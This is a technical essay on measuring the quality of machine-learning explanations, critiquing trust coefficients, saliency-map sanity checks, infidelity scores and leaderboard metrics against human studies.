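Researchers estimate informativeness by training one predictor to guess the label from the explanation and another to guess it from random noise, then comparing their uncertainty. With three equally likely labels, the noise predictor's best guess gives each a probability of one third, which leaves log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty. If the explanation lets the other predictor give the correct label a probability of 90%, 0.15 bits remain, so the explanation provides 1.43 bits of information. Researchers call this reduction in uncertainty V-information, where V is the family of predictors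 allowed. A stronger family can extract more information from the same explanation.

Zhu and Rudzicz applied both scores to pairs of sentences labeled by whether the first implies or contradicts the second. Free-text explanations showed a slight trade-off between information about the input and information about the label, while highlighted words did not. The labels came from the dataset and human annotators chose the highlighted words, so the scores don't describe any particular classifier. ChatGPT wrote the free-text explanations after seeing the label. If it had repeated the label each time, the informativeness score would have been as high as possible.

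Two other measures are designed to remove that loophole. *REV* (2022), which Zhu and Rudzicz call perhaps the closest work to their own, counts only the information an explanation adds to a vacuous one that restates the label. *RORA* (2024) identifies the parts of an explanation that leak the label and trains the predictor to ignore them. Both still use a trained predictor in place of a reader, and neither measures whether a person would understand the explanation or how long that would take.

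*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) applies the idea to classifiers with built-in explanations. Such a classifier first estimates concepts that people have named, such as whether a bird has red wings, and then predicts the species from those estimates. These estimates can also contain other information about the species. Suppose there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the species, and knowing the true wing colour removes 0.3 bits of it. If the classifier's estimate of the colour removes 0.5 bits, it contains information besides colour, and the leakage score is 0.2. Computing the score requires no human readers, but it requires correct concept labels for every image, which most datasets lack.

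Some explainers train directly on how well a second network can recover the output from the features they select, and *Hide&Seek* (2026) describes how this can go wrong. For example, a model might check a patient's age, then use blood pressure for older patients and weight for younger ones. If the explainer selects only blood pressure, its choice reveals that the patient is older, because it would have selected weight for a younger one. The second network can then recover the output without the age, so a penalty on long explanations favors leaving it out. The explanation keeps all the information about the output, but its feature recall is 50% because it includes only one of the two features the model used.

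## A trust score derived from the information transfer rate

For each condition of their 2019 experiment, Schmidt and Biessmann also divided the information transfer rate for predictions by the rate for true labels. They call the result the trust coefficient:

$$\bar T=\frac{\text{ITR with predictions}}{\text{ITR with true labels}}$$

A coefficient above 1 is meant to show that people lean towards the model's predictions more than towards the truth, and one below 1 that they rely on their own judgement. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* goes further and calls a score of exactly 1 "perfectly calibrated trust" and any lower score a sign of unwarranted distrust.

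| Task | Random highlights | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | not tested | 0.713 | 0.961 | 1.215 |
| Books | 0.673 | 0.946 | 0.956 | 0.959 |

Schmidt and Biessmann conclude from these values that COVAR's highlights made people trust the model too much on reviews, and that people in the other conditions did not tend to repeat the model's mistakes. Only the conclusion about COVAR is justified.

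The coefficient for random highlights, 0.673, is probably not comparable with the other three values. It comes from a separate experiment, which may have differed in its workers or its books, and in which the rate was 4.5% lower than without highlights. If the rate for predictions fell by that much from 0.156 bit/s, it was 0.149, and a coefficient of 0.673 then implies a rate of 0.221 for true labels. The rate with COVAR was only 0.197, and random words are unlikely to have helped people more than COVAR did.

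### Time cancels out

Schmidt and Biessmann write that the coefficient captures how long people take as well as what they answer. They want it to be low when people are sceptical and spend longer on difficult cases that the model gets wrong. But both rates come from the same labels, given in the same average time $t$. With $h$ for the human label, $m$ for the prediction and $y$ for the true label,

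$$\bar T=\frac{I(h;m)/t}{I(h;y)/t}=\frac{I(h;m)}{I(h;y)}$$

On reviews with COVAR, the coefficient is about 0.480 bits divided by 0.400 bits, or 1.2. Slower reading can change the coefficient only if it changes the labels. If the workers had spent a full minute on each review and given the same labels, both rates would have been one-ninth as high and the coefficient would still have been 1.2.

Comparing response times on reviews the model got right with those it got wrong would show whether people slow down over its mistakes. Slower responses would still be weak evidence of scepticism in this experiment, because the workers never saw the model's predictions and may have found those reviews hard.

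### A coefficient of 1 is not neutral

If people's mistakes are independent of the model's, a person's answer carries information about the model's prediction only through the true label. The model's mistakes can only weaken that link, so $I(h;m)$ cannot exceed $I(h;y)$, and the coefficient cannot exceed 1.

For reviews without highlights, the coefficient would be far below 1. People were right 78% of the time and the model 87% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.78 × 0.87 = 67.9% of reviews and both wrong on 0.22 × 0.13 = 2.9%, so they would agree on 70.7%. With evenly balanced classes and errors, 70.7% agreement corresponds to 0.128 bits and 78% accuracy to 0.240 bits, so the coefficient would be 0.128/0.240, or 0.53.

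The same calculation gives 0.53 for LIME and 0.52 for COVAR, although people were more accurate in those conditions. The neutral value hardly depends on people's accuracy because, for moderate accuracies, it is close to

$$\bar T_{\text{neutral}}\approx(2q-1)^2$$

where $q$ is the model's accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time has a neutral value of about 0.81, and one that is right 70% of the time has a neutral value of about 0.16. Two models with the same coefficient can therefore call for opposite conclusions.

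A person who labels every review correctly would score 0.44 with the 2019 model, because their labels carry 1 bit of information about the truth but only 0.44 bits about the model's predictions. This person disagrees with the model only when it is wrong, but the usual interpretation of their score is that they distrust the model without good reason.

The published 0.713 is well above 0.53. People who had seen nothing from the model made some of the same mistakes as the model more often than chance would explain.

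For books, nine equally common categories with evenly spread errors would give a neutral value of about 0.74, compared with the published 0.946. This comparison is much rougher because people did best in some of the categories where the model also did best. In one category, people were right 87% of the time and the model 98%, compared with 44% and 72% in another. Such differences can raise the neutral value even if people and the model never make the same mistake on the same book.

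### Hard reviews are enough to produce shared mistakes

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 reviews are hard and 700 are easy. People are right on half of the hard reviews and 90% of the easy ones, or 78% overall. The model gets 85 hard reviews and 45 easy ones wrong, or 13% overall. Within each group, people's mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

People will still get about half of those 85 hard reviews wrong and a tenth of the 45 easy ones. They will therefore repeat 47 of the model's 130 mistakes, or 36%, whereas people with the same accuracy would repeat 22% if their mistakes were unrelated to the model's. The coefficient rises from 0.53 to about 0.75, even though the model has not influenced anyone.

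Real reviews differ in difficulty. *Calibrating Human-AI Collaboration*, which reports a later experiment by Schmidt and Biessmann, used 50 selected film reviews that people had previously labelled without help. The share of people who labelled a review correctly ranged from 50% to 100%.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) found the same pattern in vision, comparing people with neural networks on altered pictures such as silhouettes and line drawings. People agreed with one another on which pictures were hard far more than chance would predict, and networks agreed with one another even more. But on two of the three kinds of altered picture, the overlap between people's mistakes and the networks' was close to chance. Shared difficulty therefore has to be measured for each model and task.

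Engineers face a similar problem when they run several separately written programs side by side, hoping they will fail on different inputs. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* credits Eckhardt and Lee with showing in 1985 that such programs fail together more often than independence predicts. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review this work in *Modelling software design diversity* and conclude that the assumption of independent failures is untenable.

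### How often people repeated the model's mistakes

Schmidt and Biessmann did not publish the share of the model's mistakes that people repeated, but their other figures allow a rough estimate for reviews. The estimates below assume that the model got 13% of the reviews wrong, as it did on its full test set, and that classes and errors were evenly balanced.

Let $e$ be the model's error rate, $f$ the share of its mistakes that people repeat, and $r$ people's accuracy on the reviews that the model gets right. With only two classes, anyone who disagrees with a wrong prediction is right. People's accuracy $p$ and their agreement with the model $a$ are then

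$$p=(1-e)\,r+e\,(1-f),\qquad a=(1-e)\,r+e\,f$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $r$ and leaves

$$f=\frac12+\frac{a-p}{2e}$$

Without highlights, the 0.178 bits per review correspond to 74.3% agreement. Accuracy was 78.0%, so $f$ = 0.5 + (0.743 − 0.780)/0.26 = 0.36. The table gives the results for all three conditions, along with the share of the model's mistakes that people would repeat if their own mistakes were unrelated to the model's.

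| Condition | Trust coefficient | Agreement with model | Accuracy | Model's mistakes repeated | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 0.713 | 74.3% | 78.0% | 36% | 22% |
| LIME | 0.961 | 82.1% | 81.7% | 52% | 18% |
| COVAR | 1.215 | 88.3% | 84.5% | 65% | 15% |

These shares make LIME's coefficient of 0.961 look much less reassuring. People who saw its highlights repeated about half of the model's mistakes, nearly three times as many as they would if their mistakes were unrelated to the model's. It is also odd to call trust perfectly calibrated at a coefficient of exactly 1, because under these assumptions $a$ then equals $p$, and the formula gives $f$ = 50%, meaning that people repeat half of the model's mistakes whatever its error rate.

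A coefficient well above 1 implies that people did worse than chance on the reviews that the model got wrong. Hard reviews can reduce people's accuracy to chance, but it only falls lower if something misleads them, such as sarcasm in the review or highlights that point to the wrong answer. The software assigned conditions at random for each label, so sarcastic reviews should have been about equally common in all three conditions. The rise from 36% to 65% is therefore probably due to COVAR's highlights, which always favour the class that the model predicted.

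COVAR still raised overall accuracy. In 1,000 reviews, the model would be right on 870, and people would label about 103 more of those correctly with COVAR than without highlights. On the other 130, they would label about 37 fewer correctly. The net gain is the 6.5 points of accuracy in the published results. Whether this gain outweighs the added errors depends on how much worse it is to repeat the model's mistakes than to make different ones. It would not if people were labelling the reviews to audit the model.

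The exact percentages depend on the assumptions, but the order of the conditions doesn't:

| Assumption changed | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 52% | 65% |
| Model wrong on 10% of reviews | 32% | 52% | 69% |
| Model wrong on 16% of reviews | 38% | 51% | 62% |
| Agreement worked out from the trust coefficient | 34% | 48% | 62% |

The last row partly corrects for the assumption that errors are balanced. People's errors were uneven, so calculating agreement from the rate for predictions alone probably overstates it a little. Multiplying the published coefficient by the bits that correspond to people's accuracy removes some of this overstatement. LIME then falls just below 50% instead of just above it, so its figure is best read as "about half".

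The coefficient can also change while the share of the model's mistakes that people repeat stays the same. Suppose two groups both repeat 65% of the model's mistakes. If one is right on 92% of the remaining reviews and the other on only 70%, their coefficients are about 1.28 and 1.58. The second group appears to trust the model more only because it labels reviews less accurately.

### A score that is zero for unrelated mistakes

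Geirhos and colleagues used a score with a fixed neutral point, Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{a-a_{\text{chance}}}{1-a_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{chance}}$ is the agreement that unrelated mistakes would produce, such as the 70.7% calculated for reviews without highlights. The correction matters most when both sides are accurate. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two observers, each right 95% of the time, who would agree on 90.5% of items even if their mistakes were unrelated. Kappa is 0 when mistakes are unrelated and 1 when the two always agree. The reconstructed agreement figures give a kappa of 0.12 without highlights, 0.33 with LIME and 0.52 with COVAR.

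*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows how to convert kappa into a copying probability. It models a classifier that copies another's answer with some probability and otherwise answers independently. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the copying probability. If not, kappa has to be adjusted. With that adjustment, people in the 2019 experiment behaved as if they had copied the model on 16% of reviews when they saw no highlights, 38% with LIME and 56% with COVAR. These percentages should not be taken literally, because the people who saw no highlights had nothing to copy and still scored 16%.

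Klein and colleagues point out that kappa cannot be high when the two accuracies are very different, and that it is zero whenever exactly one side makes no mistakes. The adjustment for unequal accuracies disappears if the model is right on exactly half of the test items, which is another argument for the balanced design that Hase and Bansal used. Kappa needs a margin of error too, because its 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items in the simulations by Klein and colleagues.

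### Counting repeated mistakes directly

An experimenter who has the labels, predictions and true answers can skip this reconstruction and count how often people gave the same wrong answer as the model on the items it got wrong. In the 2019 review task, this would have given about 400 labels per condition, enough for a margin of error of about 5 points if the labels were independent. Publishing the percentage agreement with the accuracy would also have been enough, because the formula for $f$ is exact for two classes. The assumption of balanced errors was needed only to recover agreement from bits.

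People without explanations also repeated about 36% of the model's mistakes, so their share belongs next to this figure. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) records each person's answer before they see the AI's, to tell whether they adopted the AI's mistake or had already made it. Over-reliance is then the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those in which the two answers differ and the AI is wrong.

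*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* proposes changing the task to measure reliance instead of agreement. People would see a new item without the model's prediction or an explanation, and choose whether to answer it themselves or leave it to the model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) asks researchers to distinguish how much people rely on an AI from whether that reliance is appropriate. The proposed task can measure both if the experimenter reports people's choices separately for items the model gets right and items it gets wrong.

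Schmidt and Biessmann relied more on direct counts in their later work. In a follow-up experiment, they separately measured how often people agreed with the true labels and with the model's predictions, using reviews chosen so that the model was right on 80% of the positive ones and 80% of the negative ones. According to the Berlin School of Economics' *Do we trust AI more if it's more transparent?*, their study with Timm Teubner found that people made up to six times more mistakes by following wrong predictions than by ignoring correct ones.

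## Do the measures rank explanations alike?

If an automatic score ranked explanation methods in the same order as tests with people, researchers could skip those tests. Checking whether the rankings agree requires scoring the same explanations both ways. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) did this with photographs of faces.

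### Faces uncovered a few pixels at a time

The classifier was EmoPy, an open-source network used to distinguish angry faces from happy ones. Three explanation methods scored each pixel's importance to the prediction: the gradient, guided backpropagation and layerwise relevance propagation. The last passes the prediction's score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at every layer.

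For each method, the researchers showed only a face's highest-scoring pixels, in ten steps that began at 5% and 6% of the pixels and ended at 60%. Sixty-two crowd workers each saw ten faces this way with all three methods, or 300 pictures per person. For each picture, they answered "anger", "happiness" or "I don't know".

People were most accurate with guided backpropagation, followed by layerwise relevance propagation and then the gradient. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. At 60%, everyone labelled every face correctly.

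For the automatic score, Biessmann and Refiano gave the same masked pictures to the network and measured its accuracy. No method consistently ranked first, and the gradient, which ranked last with people, sometimes ranked first. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021), whose full title ends "Are Not Correlated", describes the same experiment more briefly. Neither version reports a correlation coefficient. With only three methods, a coefficient would mean little, because two unrelated rankings of three items have a one in six chance of being identical.

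A bigger problem is the network, whose average F1 was only 0.59. Its published precision and recall are enough to reconstruct what it did on the 114 faces in the dataset:

| | Network: anger | Network: happiness |
|---|---|---|
| True anger | 21 | 24 |
| True happiness | 23 | 46 |

It was right on 67 faces. Answering "happiness" every time would have been right on 69.

The labels of a person who classifies all 114 faces correctly share only 0.013 bits per face with the network's predictions. If Biessmann and Refiano had measured information transfer rate against those predictions, the people who did best in their experiment would have scored almost zero. Their ranking shows which pixels make an expression easy to recognise, but very little about whether anyone understood the network.

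The accuracy figures also combine how often people gave a label with how often the label was right. When 6% of the pixels were visible, 64% of answers were "I don't know". These answers must have counted as mistakes, because accuracy was as low as 20% on the most heavily masked pictures, and guessing would give 50%. With few pixels visible, people gave a label almost twice as often with guided backpropagation as with the gradient, so some of guided backpropagation's lead may come from people being readier to answer.

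The same applies to the paper's finding that people repeated the network's mistakes more often with guided backpropagation. Suppose the network is wrong on 100 pictures. People label 30 of them with the gradient and 60 with guided backpropagation, and two thirds of their labels are right in both cases. They repeat 10 of the network's mistakes with the gradient and 20 with guided backpropagation, although their labels are equally reliable.

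The automatic score is also flawed because it compares the network's prediction on the masked picture with the true emotion. If the network classifies an angry face as happy, a faithful explanation keeps the pixels that caused the mistake, so the network repeats it and the explanation gets a lower score. The network was wrong on 41% of the faces. Comparing its prediction on the masked picture with its prediction on the full picture would have avoided this problem and might have made the ranking more stable.

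### Guided backpropagation and random weights

The weight-resetting test in the study of broken dog classifiers came from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues published in 2018, a year before the face experiment. At each step of the resetting, they compared the new attribution map with the trained network's original map, for instance by correlating the ranks of the pixels.

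Randomising just the top layer destroys the network's ability to classify, so a map of the reasons for its prediction should change. Gradient maps did change, but guided backpropagation's maps stayed almost the same while the upper layers were random. In a related test, the researchers trained a network on shuffled labels and checked whether its maps differed from those of a normally trained network.

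Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed mathematically in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, regardless of the network's decision.

This probably explains the face results too. Someone trying to spot a smile needs the outlines of the mouth and eyes, and a method that reconstructs the picture supplies them. Guided backpropagation can therefore rank first with people and do badly on the randomisation test for the same reason, so the two results don't conflict. A fourth group of pictures, with the visible pixels chosen by an edge detector that uses no network, would have settled this. If people had done just as well with those, the human ranking would not have measured how well the methods explain EmoPy.

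### Objections to the randomisation test

An explainer can pass the randomisation test by producing noise. If it ignores the network and draws a new random map each time, its maps will have no similarity to one another, which is the best possible score. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They also point out that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. Parts of the picture that strongly activate those layers will probably still have a strong effect on the output, so even a faithful map should keep some of its original shape. They found that the test ranks explainers differently from measures of faithfulness, and conclude that the test is unsuitable for ranking explainers.

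Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that some of the 2018 results may be due to the tasks. If every picture is a white digit on a black background, any network, trained or random, has little to respond to except the digit, so similar maps don't prove that the explainer ignores the network.

Zafar and colleagues ran a version of the test on text classifiers, randomising the layers that make the final decision but keeping the pretrained part that reads the text. On the Wikipedia articles, one of these partly randomised classifiers still gave the same answer as the trained one 97% of the time. Another was right on only 5% of articles, so swapping its two labels would make it right on 95%. Both still separated the two classes of article almost perfectly. A faithful explainer could reasonably highlight many of the same words for them as for the trained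 versions.

Zafar and colleagues' comparison of words with sentences shows another difficulty. For each text, they took the top quarter of words or sentences from the trained and the untrained classifier, and measured overlap as the number in both lists divided by the number in either. With BERT on film reviews, the two lists shared no sentences in 49% of reviews and no words in 8%. They took this as evidence that sentences are more robust.

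Reviews average about ten sentences. If the top quarter means two of them, two randomly chosen pairs of sentences have nothing in common 62% of the time, while two random quarters of a 232-word review almost always share some words. The median overlap between random lists would therefore be zero for sentences and about 14% for words. The published medians differed by 17 points, so random selection alone could produce most of that difference.

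Their other test is more convincing. It compares two fully trained classifiers that differ only in their random starting weights and give nearly identical answers. The classifiers' lists of top sentences were identical for 53% of the reviews, whereas two pairs of sentences picked at random from ten would match only 2% of the time.

The randomisation test is still worth running. If randomising every trained weight leaves a map unchanged, there needs to be a good reason, such as a task that gives the network nothing else to respond to. A map that changes has met only a very weak requirement, and a larger change does not make it better than another map.

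### Setting the correctness by hand

Comparisons of existing explainers have an inherent weakness because the explainers differ in appearance and complexity as well as in faithfulness. Baer and colleagues review three such studies of images. Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between automatic scores and how well people performed with an AI's help. Colin and colleagues found no clear link between automatic scores and how well people predicted a model, and on some datasets people predicted the model less accurately when explanations were more correct. Kares and colleagues compared three methods using automatic scores, people's performance and people's opinions, and the best method depended on which of the three was used.

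The experiment with wiggly curves avoids this problem by changing only the position of the highlighting. Each curve had 200 points, 30 of them in the deciding peak or valley. The researchers moved the highlighted stretch by four or five points to reduce the overlap from 100% to 85%, and by nine points to reduce it to 70%. The stretch stayed the same length, so its recall and precision for the decisive points fell together. Each participant saw one level of overlap, practised on 20 curves with feedback after each, and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

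| Overlap | Correct predictions | Difference from full overlap (95% interval) | Named the deciding pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | – | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −14.8 to +1.7 points | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −22.2 to −7.0 points | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −24.0 to −9.0 points | 2 of 48 |

People's predictions were less accurate on average when overlap was lower, so on this evidence the automatic and human measures rank explanations alike. But accuracy did not fall in proportion to overlap. With complete overlap, people did 19 points better than guessing. At 70% overlap, they did only 4.4 points better, less than a quarter of that gain. The further drop to 55% made little difference, and the researchers could rule out an additional loss of 10 points or more.

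Baer and colleagues think there is a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%. If so, raising an automatic score from 55% to 70% would look impressive but wouldn't help people, while an equal improvement higher up could help them a lot. The threshold probably depends on the task, since a slightly misplaced highlight hides more of a narrow peak in a noisy curve than of a dog in a photograph.

The human measures did not agree perfectly with one another either. At full overlap, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the classes correctly, but only 12 of them could name the pattern. Slightly more people named it at 85% overlap than at 100%, though the difference could easily be due to chance. People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to their performance. At full overlap, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% overlap, where people did barely better than guessing, 37% still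 agreed.

The study had no group without highlighting, so it cannot show whether the misplaced highlights were useless or harmful. Its simulated AI was also always right, so understanding the AI was the same as solving the task. In the face experiment, the two were almost unrelated.

### Deleting words and deleting sentences

In the appendix to their study of highlighted words and sentences, Zafar and colleagues compare the information transfer rate with an automatic score called infidelity. Researchers use this name for several related calculations. Zafar and colleagues delete the highlighted units from the text, starting with the most important, until the classifier changes its prediction. Their infidelity score is the share of the text deleted, so lower is better.

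| Texts | Highlighted unit | Infidelity | Information transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | Words | 15% | 0.005 |
| IMDb reviews | Sentences | 61% | 0.009 |
| Wikipedia articles | Words | 38% | 0.0007 |
| Wikipedia articles | Sentences | 57% | 0.0018 |

For both kinds of text, word-level explanations score better on infidelity, while sentence-level explanations score better on the information transfer rate. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that the important words are scattered so widely that most of the sentences must be removed before the prediction changes.

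Infidelity favours words over sentences regardless of the explainer, so it should not be used to compare units of different sizes. Any set of sentences is also a set of words, so the smallest deletion that changes the prediction can never be larger for words than for sentences. Suppose a 230-word review has ten sentences of equal length, and six of them contain one enthusiastic word each. Deleting those six words removes 2.6% of the text, while deleting the six sentences removes 60%.

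The test is fairer when the units are the same. For words in IMDb reviews, SHAP had an infidelity of 15% and Integrated Gradients 39%. The human test did not compare these two methods, so nobody knows whether people would have ranked them the same way.

The two scores also covered different amounts of each explanation. People saw highlights on only 10% of each text, with long sentences cut short to stay within the limit, while infidelity for sentences depended on the order of importance through more than half of the text. A ranking could be excellent at the top and poor further down. The differences in people's accuracy were also uncertain, so the opposite rankings are weak evidence that the measures conflict in general.

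### Automatic scores and people's ratings

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) compared more systems in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, though these were question-answering systems rather than classifiers. Each system reads Wikipedia passages, answers a question and lists the sentences that support its answer. A public leaderboard ranks the systems by joint F1. This score measures agreement with human rationales, because it combines how well the answer and the supporting sentences match those that people had marked as correct.

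The researchers tested ten systems from the leaderboard and five artificial ones, such as one that gives the correct answer with random sentences. Seventy-five crowd workers each rated 25 answers from a single system, with five workers per system.

Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5. The researchers used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the two scores put three pairs out of four in the same order.

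The official correct answers and sentences had a perfect joint F1, but eight other systems had higher usability ratings. One of these gave the correct answer and listed every sentence in the passages, about 41 in total. Its rating was 85.8 out of 100, compared with 83.3 for the official answers and sentences. With five raters per system, a difference of 2.5 points is very weak evidence that it was more usable.

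The disagreement also looks smaller when the systems' average ratings are compared. Nine of the ten real systems had an official joint F1. Among the 36 pairs of these nine, the system with the higher joint F1 had the higher usability rating in 25 cases and the lower one in five, with six ties. That gives a Kendall's tau of about 0.6. The published correlations appear to count each participant separately, so differences between individual raters lower them.

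Noise limits any comparison of this kind. If a rating's reliability is $r_1$ and an automatic score's is $r_2$, where 1 means that a repeat of the measurement would give the same ranking, the expected correlation between them is at most

$$\sqrt{r_1\,r_2}$$

If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the automatic score has a reliability of 1, the expected correlation between them is only 0.71, even if the score is perfect. Schuff and colleagues found low agreement between raters, which they expected because they wanted subjective opinions. A low correlation with such ratings is due only partly to flaws in the automatic score.

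Noise in people's ratings is unlikely to be the only reason for the low correlations, though. Schuff and colleagues cite a study of written explanations by Clinciu and colleagues, in which the best of 11 automatic scores had a correlation of 0.39 with people's ratings. Two of the human ratings, for clarity and informativeness, had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, which would be impossible if the ratings were too noisy to correlate with anything. In a similar study by Kayser and colleagues, the best of ten automatic scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with people's ratings.

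Ratings of the artificial systems also depended on what people were asked. One system paired random answers with the official supporting sentences. People gave it 5.4 out of 7 for helping them decide whether the answer was correct, but only 2.1 for helping them understand how the system had chosen it. No single automatic score could match both ratings. Both are reasonable, because good evidence can show that a random answer is wrong but not how the system chose it.

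Schuff and colleagues also report that the correlation between joint F1 and people's ratings fell over time and became negative. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being good when people start to aim for it. That may be right, but they had only ten real systems, and only a few can come from any one year. If the newer systems also had similar scores, raters would have smaller differences in quality to detect, and the correlation would fall even if nobody had aimed at the score.

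### When a disagreement points to a fault

Two measures of different things should disagree on some items, and researchers can often predict which ones. When EmoPy calls an angry face happy, the pixels that best preserve its prediction are likely to be those that look least angry. An explanation that scores well for faithfulness is then likely to score badly for helping people see the true emotion. When the network is right, the same pixels can score well on both measures. Researchers could therefore report the two rankings separately for right and wrong predictions. They should expect the rankings to conflict on wrong predictions, but a conflict that persists on right ones would have to be explained some other way.

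A measure can also be checked on its own, using explanations whose order from best to worst is already known. For example, a ten-word explanation might contain all four gold features of a 40-word review. Replacing five of its words at random with words from the rest of the review lowers feature recall from 100% to 50% on average, and replacing all ten lowers it to zero. Pure noise gets the best score on the randomisation test, so the test fails this check as a way of ranking explainers. EmoPy's automatic score fails whenever the network is wrong, because replacing the pixels behind a mistake can improve it.

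People's accuracy on the faces might well pass this test, since random pixels would make the expressions harder to see. But an edge detector might beat all three explanation methods. The measure would still be working properly, but it would be a mistake to interpret the result as understanding of the network.
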